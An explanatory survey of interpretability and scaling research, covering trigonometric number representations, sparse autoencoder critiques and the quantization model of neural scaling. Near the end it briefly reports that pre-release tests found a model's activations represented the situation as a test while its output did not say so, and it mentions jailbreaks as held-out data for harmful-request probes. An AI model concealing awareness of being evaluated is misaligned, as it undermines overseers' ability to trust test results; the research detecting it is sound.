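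The answer begins to emerge at layer 18, but a circle of answer months appears only around layers 22 to 25. The circle that Engels and colleagues found therefore seems to supply the input, while the addition happens elsewhere. Their description of it as the fundamental unit of computation for these tasks doesn't hold for this model, though nobody has repeated the tracing in Mistral.

### Numbers on a helix

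If the model adds months as ordinary numbers, the next step is to ask how it represents those numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They model the activation at a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

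where C is a matrix that they fit by regression. With a single period T, the numbers would wind around a circle while also moving along a line, like a spring. With four periods, four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from sharp peaks in the data, and chose 100 partly because people count in tens.

A model could add two numbers by adding their angles, as on the clock face, with each circle representing the remainder after division by a different period. On the circle with period 10, the number 27 is at 7/10 of a turn and 35 is at 5/10. Together these make one full turn and 2/10, so the sum ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 62/100 of a turn, the position of 62.

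To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a problem such as 41 + 35. They replaced the activation at 41 with the fitted helix for 27 and measured how much the score of 62, the answer to 27 + 35, rose. The table compares this method in GPT-J with copying the entire activation and with copying only the nine directions along which the activations vary most.

| Task | Entire activation | Helix | Nine main directions |
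|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect. Most of that came from the circles, which scored 6.83 without the line. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result isn't explained by the formula's flexibility alone. But on three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the nine generic directions, so it leaves out something the model uses for those tasks.

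In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use the Clock, the rotation method known from small networks. But they couldn't isolate the step that defines the Clock, in which two helices are combined into a third. They also found that the helix for a + b mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

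### Or many narrow rules?

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined arithmetic in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found no single method. They describe a "bag of heuristics" in which each neuron follows a narrow rule. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers. For 226 − 68, that rule combined with one for answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for another range could narrow these to 158.

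Llama-3-8B needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a type of rule, counting a match when the problems that activated a neuron most overlapped enough with those the rule covers. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B left almost no correct answers.

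Both papers can be right about what the neurons do. "The first number is even" is a rule and also a position on the circle with period 2. A neuron sensitive to one direction of the helix will respond to a regular set of numbers and so look like a heuristic, which is why the 91% figure doesn't count against the helix.

Feucht and colleagues' results show how narrow rules and circular representations could work together. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that add numbers, months, days and hours. Without these neurons, Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they were the only active neurons in that layer's MLP, accuracy was still 86%. For questions about hours, one neuron multiplies a signal for whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a signal for whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. It therefore responds to 15:00 plus six hours.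 This rule is narrow on its own, but the neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the sum's position on that group's circle.

The papers conflict over whether the rules form an algorithm. For addition in Llama, the evidence now favors an organized method, because nothing would make unrelated rules add up to the right angle. Nikankin and colleagues also covered multiplication and division, where the helix fits less well. A looser collection of rules may describe those operations better.

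### Why months form a circle

Some of the periodicity is already in the training text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a count of how often each number occurs. They also found that a peak in a model's representation is poor evidence that the model has learned anything useful about numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation no better than chance. For the transformer, the probe got 85% of the way from chance to perfect. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks survived but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

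For months, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives a mathematical explanation. It starts with how much more often than chance two words appear near each other:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

Here P_ij is how often words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is how often they would if they were unrelated. Words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance have M = 1. Simple word-embedding models choose vectors whose products reproduce M as closely as possible. To do this, they find patterns v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and use those with the largest λ as coordinates.

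Now suppose that M depends only on how far apart two words are in the year. With four seasons, let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbors and 0.2 for opposites. The row for winter is then (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), and each later row is the same list shifted by one place. This matrix has four patterns:

| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | λ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
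| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The first pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two place the seasons on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These two patterns must have the same λ, because moving every season along by one place turns one pattern into the other and leaves M unchanged. If their λ values differed, the seasons would lie on an oval. The last pattern is much weaker and adds only a small zigzag.

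For the 12 months, the corresponding pair is cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12) for month k. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, faster waves have smaller λ and appear as ripples on the main circle. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia closely follow this curve, except for kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the symmetry.

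The circle remains even when every co-occurrence between two months is removed. Words like "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and the months' co-occurrences with just ten such words were enough to restore the order. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the theory to hierarchies of concepts. They predicted that the strongest patterns would separate plants from animals and weaker ones would separate birds from fish, and found this in word vectors and in Gemma 2B.

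This is some of the best support for the physics approach to language models. Physicists routinely derive waves from a symmetry, and the same argument here predicts a model's internal shapes from word counts and a couple of fitted constants. But the proofs cover only simple word-embedding models, and the predicted sizes of the waves are often wrong even when their proportions are right.

The same result shows that a circle in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model does modular arithmetic, since word vectors form a circle of months even though they do no addition. Interventions give better evidence that models compute with the number circles than with the month circle. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary addition and used them to change Llama's answers about months, days and hours, but they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength.

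## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses?

Tegmark's group used sparse autoencoders to find the circular representations of days and months, but the autoencoders' training doesn't require a dictionary entry to be a concept the model uses. In 2024 and 2025 the group published two papers that found order in these dictionaries and two that found serious faults. Engels and Tegmark are authors of all four.

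### Shapes in the dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues treated the dictionary entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, as a cloud of points and looked for structure at three scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms. If the model stores "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern. They computed the difference between every pair of entries and grouped similar differences, but they "found mostly noise".

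They suspected that properties unrelated to meaning were getting in the way, and found one, word length, in the model's own activations. In a made-up example, each word has two numbers for its meaning and a third for its length in letters:

- Austria is (0, 0, 7) and Vienna is (1, 0, 6), so the step is (1, 0, −1).
- Switzerland is (0, 1, 11) and Bern is (1, 1, 4), so the step is (1, 0, −7).

Without the third number, both steps are (1, 0). Li and colleagues removed such distractions by finding directions along which groups differ a lot while their members differ little, and the parallelograms in the activations became much clearer. But the researchers have to specify which pairs belong together, and with thousands of dimensions to choose from, the method can make even arbitrary groups look distinct. They don't report testing it on shuffled groups or new pairs, so this is weak evidence, and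 it concerns activations rather than dictionary entries.

They tested the middle scale more carefully. They recorded which entries were active in blocks of 256 tokens from 50,000 documents, then calculated the correlation between each pair of entries. For example, if two entries are each active in 30 of 100 blocks, both would be active in about 9 by chance. If both are active in 20, their correlation is 0.52. Grouping the entries by these correlations alone produced one "lobe" for code and mathematics and another for English text.

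Entries in the same lobe also tend to point in similar directions. A classifier predicted an entry's lobe from its direction better than from random directions, by 74 standard deviations. Groups based only on direction also matched the lobes better than shuffled groups did, by 954 standard deviations. These results rule out chance, but with about 16,000 entries, even a modest effect can be many standard deviations from chance. Simple word lists also give similar vectors to words that occur together, so the lobes may reflect which topics share documents rather than a division of labor inside the model.

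At the largest scale, the cloud is much wider in some directions than in others. Li and colleagues fitted a power law in layer 12, under which the variance along the 100th widest direction is about 11% of that along the widest. They compared this with a perfectly round cloud, which is a weak baseline. The model's own activations follow the power law much less clearly, so the shape may come partly from how the dictionary is trained. They call the shape a "fractal cucumber" and don't explain why any of these patterns form.

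### Entries that are active too often

Although training favors entries that are rarely active, some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and their meaning is often unclear. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense entries are an accident of training. They removed the directions spanned by one dictionary's dense entries from Gemma's activations, and a new dictionary trained on what was left had far fewer dense entries. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries, dense entries appeared as before. The dense entries therefore reflect signals present in the model's activations.

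Most dictionary entries that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. A dictionary can add an entry only in positive amounts, so it needs two entries to represent both directions along a line. Some frequently active entries track the distance from the start of a sentence, and others make next words that begin with a particular letter more likely. Removing one pair lowered the model's uncertainty about the next token, so the model uses that direction.

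Another group of pairs seems to have no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one entry or the other and had a second language model judge which topic the resulting text was closer to. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judgment was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when the second model's examples came from the same document, but in 53–80% when they came from other documents. The model seems to use these directions as temporary labels, which no list of fixed concepts can describe. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense entries.

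### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary also fails to reproduce part of each activation, and earlier researchers had found that this error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked what the error consists of. If a dictionary merely lacks an entry for carburetors, the error at "carburetor" should lie roughly along the carburetor direction, and a linear formula should be able to predict it from the activation. They therefore split each activation into three parts:

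activation = sum of entries + linearly predictable error + nonlinear error.

Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear formula explained 15–72% of the variation in the error. A linear probe explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared size. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active entries was fixed. A better procedure for choosing entries cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. New dictionaries trained on each kind of error left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error. That gap is too small to prove that the two kinds are fundamentally different. It is more worrying that larger dictionaries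 didn't reduce the nonlinear error in the middle layers, though it did fall a little in some other layers.

Curved features, such as the circle of days, might cause a different problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budget. A dictionary divides its N entries among features so as to minimize

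Σ p_i L_i(n_i),

where p_i is how often feature i occurs and L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains when it has n_i entries. A yes-or-no feature needs only one entry. A circle can take dozens, each covering a shorter arc, and another entry for a common circle may lower the loss more than the first entry for a rare feature. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

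Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary entries representing it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the size of the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 1,000 times as large finds about 126 times as many features.

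Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, which is more realistic, adding dictionary entries stopped helping after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The paper estimates α at 0.5 to 0.7, but this looks like a mistake. In real dictionaries, the entries' frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. The paper's formula sets this slope equal to −(1+α), so α would be negative and the problem would not arise. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open for real models.

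*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) has since reported that sparse autoencoders split curved features among many partly redundant dictionary entries, so anyone who reads the entries one at a time is likely to miss the curve. The result doesn't show that dictionaries leave out rare features.

### Do dictionary entries make better probes?

If a dictionary has found the right concepts, a probe that uses a few of its entries should need little data and not rely on irrelevant patterns. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

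Kantamneni and colleagues compared the dictionary probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbors, decision trees and a small neural network. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they selected whichever standard method did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with the dictionary probes added to the options. With plenty of clean data, adding the probes lowered the average score slightly. The researchers had expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions.

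| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with changes such as translated text or altered names |

Dictionary probes gave no overall advantage in any of them. For wrong labels and shifted data, where validation scores are misleading, the researchers compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. In one failure, a dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

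An apparent success for dictionary probes also shrank under a fairer comparison. Probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When they could use the highest value of each entry anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of the 60 tasks tested, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. Once the baselines could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that this was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win!"

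In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful requests. Their hardest test included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that the probes had not been trained on. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999. A single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 entries together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

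The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They said that the probing result alone would not have been enough, but that other groups had also found the tool disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them. They suspected that the field had overinvested in sparse autoencoders, though they didn't call them useless.

### Finding concepts nobody asked about

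In the discussion below the post, Samuel Marks, Tegmark's co-author on *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that DeepMind had chosen the wrong test, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce much better probes. A DeepMind author replied that a slightly lower score would have been fine, but a clear gap suggested that the dictionaries lacked the right concepts. Marks's objection is reasonable for probes limited to a few entries, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe on the dictionary's entire reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, by 0.048 with the original dictionary. Some of the relevant information must be in what the dictionary leaves out.

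Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a broader defense in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). They argue that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts researchers haven't identified, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs or a new predictor of health.

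In DeepMind's own experiment, for example, one of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset through an entry that responded to ungrammatical text. They later found the same errors with an ordinary probe, by checking sentences where its predictions differed from the labels. But they point out that the dictionary made the work considerably easier, and that an ordinary probe might miss a misleading pattern if it were only the second or third most important.

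There is a decent case for using dictionaries to generate hypotheses. In the same discussion, a DeepMind author compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into useful groups without revealing a model's "true representational directions". Marks largely agreed and said he had always used them that way.

### Tests and alternatives in 2026

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used artificial data built from known features. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variation. A dictionary can evidently reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its entries don't match the true features. How far this applies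 to language models depends on how closely the artificial data resembles their activations.

Other researchers are trying to do without dictionaries. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are readable enough to study directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni (now at Anthropic) and colleagues (2026) replace the dictionary's entries with ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. This training also rewards reconstruction rather than faithful explanation, so the researchers checked those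 findings with other methods.

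## Are neural scaling laws built from discrete skills?

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, yet particular abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once. To explain this, Michaud, Liu, Tegmark and a fourth colleague suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. Each piece is a fact, an algorithm or some other skill that a network either has or lacks. The smooth curve would then be an average over a great many small jumps.

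If this is right, understanding a network means listing its quanta. Researchers could also forecast a new ability by estimating how often the training text requires it.

### From a list of skills to a power law

The quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems, such as guessing the next word, break down into separate skills. A network's loss depends only on which of these it has learned.
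2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network simply gets further down the same list.
3. The frequency with which predictions call for each skill follows a power law.

By the third hypothesis, the share of predictions that need the k-th skill on the list is

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

Suppose that each prediction needs only one skill, and that learning any skill removes the same amount of loss wherever that skill applies. A network with the first n skills then still does badly on every prediction that needs a later one. Adding up the shares of those predictions gives

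L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α,

where L_∞ is the loss that would remain even with every skill. The difference on the left is the reducible loss. If α is 0.5, a network that learns four times as many skills has half the reducible loss, because 4^−0.5 = 0.5.

To get scaling laws from this, Michaud and colleagues also need to know how many skills a network can learn:

- **Parameters.** If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network four times as large learns four times as many skills. The exponent for size is α, or 0.5 in the example.
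- **Data.** If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, rarer skills take more data. A skill four times as far down the list is 4^1.5 = 8 times as rare, so halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much data. The exponent for data is α/(α+1), or 1/3.
- **Training steps.** If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for steps is also α/(α+1).

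The model therefore links the exponents for size and data. Michaud and colleagues checked this link against published exponents, but the results were too messy to support or contradict the model.

Marcus Hutter had already derived a scaling law for data by assuming that features occur with power-law frequencies and that one example is enough to learn each feature. The quantization model adds a scaling law for network size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies the idea to AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, where the frequencies of positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law.

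### A test with 500 small tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data they had built from separate skills. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, indicating which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask has its own three positions among the last 100 bits, and the network has to output whether the number of ones there is odd or even. If a subtask uses positions 4, 17 and 80 and the bits there are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 25 times as often as the tenth most common.

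Small networks learned each subtask abruptly after a long plateau, roughly from most to least frequent. The average loss fell smoothly along a power law, as the model predicts.

The exponents matched the predictions less closely. For training steps, the predicted exponent is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. One reason is that networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with learning time growing as the −0.81 power of frequency instead of the −1 power. Accounting for this raises the prediction only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may arise because there are only 500 subtasks, so the loss approaches zero as a network learns the last of them. For data, the exponent was also well above the prediction when α was small, although the number of subtasks learned grew about as expected.

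The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth power law, but the researchers chose both the skills and their frequencies, so it doesn't establish that language works the same way.

### Jumps on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence in language using Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. They recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. Across the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so halving the loss requires a model about 4,200 times as large. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit this trend, and they left it out.

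If each token depended on a single skill, the loss on that token should drop once, at the size where models acquire the skill. The loss followed this pattern on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token "monogenic" if it depends on one skill, or quantum, and "polygenic" if it depends on many.

The second term makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that treating scaling as a smooth process could be the simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

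Another objection, argued by Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors in 2023, is that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. For example, a ten-token answer might earn credit only if every token is right, with the model equally likely to get each one right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
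| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily on each token, but its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. This could explain many of the jumps on benchmarks. It doesn't explain the jumps on the 500 subtasks or on single Pythia tokens, because the researchers measured those using the loss itself, which can reflect partial progress.

Even a real, sudden drop in the loss can follow gradual learning. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up "quiet" internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task.

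### Sorting predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta of a language model directly. The gradient of the loss on a token measures how a small change to each weight would affect that loss. If the model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should involve many of the same weights and point in similar directions. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then grouped the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

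Many of the 400 clusters were coherent, but not all. One contained places where the text continues a numbered sequence, even though the numbers differed. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained the comma after phrases such as "a few moments later".

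If the clusters are skills, their sizes should follow the same power law as the skills' frequencies. The loss exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and consider the two values roughly consistent.

The test provides only weak evidence. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 for a network trained on the 500 subtasks, where the true slope is −1.4. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope of −1.24 also allows loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss would take a model about five times as large if the exponent were 0.44, and more than 30 million times as large if it were 0.04.

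### Do skills build on one another?

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so how soon a network learns one depends only on how common it is. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this assumption with a new version of the parity task. Several subtasks can be active at once, and the network then has to find the parity of all their bits together.

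The main experiment used five equally common tasks: four simple subtasks that used four bits each, and a composite task that combined all 16. Networks learned the simple subtasks first, and 27 of 40 then learned the composite one. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples.

The quantization model implies the opposite, since removing the simple subtasks makes the composite task more common. A likely explanation is that a network that already computes the four simple parities only has to combine four bits, while a network without them has to discover a rule about 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite task faster and more often than networks with one, as expected if the second layer builds on the first.

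Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark caution that the task is fairly contrived. Many specialized networks, such as those in self-driving cars, learn well from narrow data. Still, a realistic list of skills would probably have to include prerequisites. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model can acquire a skill only after it has learned all the lower-level skills it requires.

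Skills can interact even when none depends on another. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that networks trained on the original kind of parity task, with one subtask switched on at a time, learn in stages. Weights useful for common skills change much faster than weights useful for rare ones, so the skills hardly affect each other. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an interaction in a network trained on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, and performance on it began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the common task. Tegmark and his co-authors call this the Domino effect.

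They attribute it to training methods such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight. In the extreme case, the method keeps only the sign of each update. Suppose the common task calls for changing three weights by (10, −10, 10) and the rare one by (1, 1, −1). The sum is (11, −9, 9), whose signs are +, − and +, the same as for the common task alone. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's updates shrink to zero. The signs are then +, + and −, and the rare task gets full-size steps.

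If every skill takes the same time once its turn comes, learning four times as many takes four times as long, rather than eight times as in the earlier example. The exponent for steps is then α instead of α/(α+1). Real models don't clearly favor either formula. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's set of language models for studying scaling, the exponent for size is about 0.34. The quantization model predicts about 0.25 for data or steps, and the Domino version predicts 0.34. DeepMind's fit gave 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same data gave 0.37. In Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of only 0.037 to 0.06 during training, below even the 0.077 predicted by the quantization model.

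*Physics of Skill Learning* also describes a toy model in which 1,000 skills share too few parameters, so progress on one can help or harm another. If the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the quantization model predicts an exponent of zero for model size, while the toy model gives about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla. This may be a coincidence, because the same paper shows that changing Adam's settings changed the exponents of networks trained on the 500 subtasks. Scaling laws therefore depend partly on the training method, not only on the frequencies of the skills.

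### Are skills stored in separate places?

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module", which suggests that one could cut it out of a network. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, the researchers tried something close to this with networks trained on two families of parity tasks. They removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the network's ability to do one family. A little retraining often restored some performance on the other family too. The two families were much more entangled in some runs than in others. Further training on the first family, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons toward zero, completely removed the ability to do the second.

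They found a similar lack of separation in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They removed the neurons that seemed to matter least for predicting Python code from one version of the model, and random neurons from another. After a moderate amount of retraining, both versions did equally well, so the method didn't identify neurons specific to Python, though the model may still have some.

Their method for choosing neurons was simple, and a more sophisticated one might work better. A skill could also be discrete without having its own neurons, like a feature in superposition. These results therefore don't count against the scaling law, but they make it look harder to take a network apart one skill at a time.

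### Scaling without skills

An older explanation ties the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data varies. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived this from approximation theory, according to Michaud and colleagues. Roughly, a network divides the possible inputs into small regions and fits a simple rule in each. Halving the width of every region takes twice as many regions on a line, four times as many on a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. If the rule in each region is a straight-line fit, the squared error falls as the fourth power of the width, so the exponent for network size is 4/d in d dimensions. An exponent of 0.083 would mean about 48 dimensions. On this account, predictions improve a little everywhere as networks grow, without the network suddenly gaining any skill.

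Ziming Liu, who helped develop the quantization model, later co-authored a competing explanation of scaling laws. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study a toy network that compresses up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then recovers them. If the network stores only the most common features, the loss depends on how often the other features occur, following the same formula as in the quantization model.

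But if the network stores nearly all the features in overlapping directions, most of the error comes from interference between them. In a network of width m, the directions are arrows in m dimensions, and two random arrows of length 1 have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss therefore also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as they aren't too uneven.

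Liu, Liu and Gore tested this on four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size was proportional to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens were roughly inversely proportional to width, as predicted. Token frequencies also support this account, since they are roughly inversely proportional to frequency rank. If each token were a skill, the quantization model would then predict almost no gain from size, though a defender of that model could reply that tokens aren't skills.

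These fits also raise a question about the earlier Pythia result. Liu, Liu and Gore subtract the loss that no increase in size could remove. Michaud and colleagues seem to have fitted their exponent of 0.083 to the total loss, although their theory concerns only the reducible part. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a width exponent of 0.91 corresponds to a parameter exponent of about 0.36. The quantization model would then predict a slope of −1.36 for the gradient clusters, which is also compatible with the measured −1.24.

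The superposition account also has gaps. Liu, Liu and Gore didn't solve their toy model mathematically, and they say nothing definite about data or training steps. They also leave out the loss from the processing between a model's input and output. They expect this loss to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width.

### Predicting an exponent from text

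The most precise prediction so far concerns data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the idea that a model trained on more text can make use of words further back. Their derivation has three steps:

1. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)).
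2. The more preceding tokens a reader knows, the less uncertain the next one is. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^−γ.
3. If a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, its reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For *TinyStories*, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. With 100 times as much text, the usable context becomes about 14 times as long and the reducible loss falls to about 43% of its previous value. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

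Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. They also plotted the loss separately for each context length. When rescaled with β and γ, these curves nearly coincided, which a chance match of a single exponent wouldn't produce.

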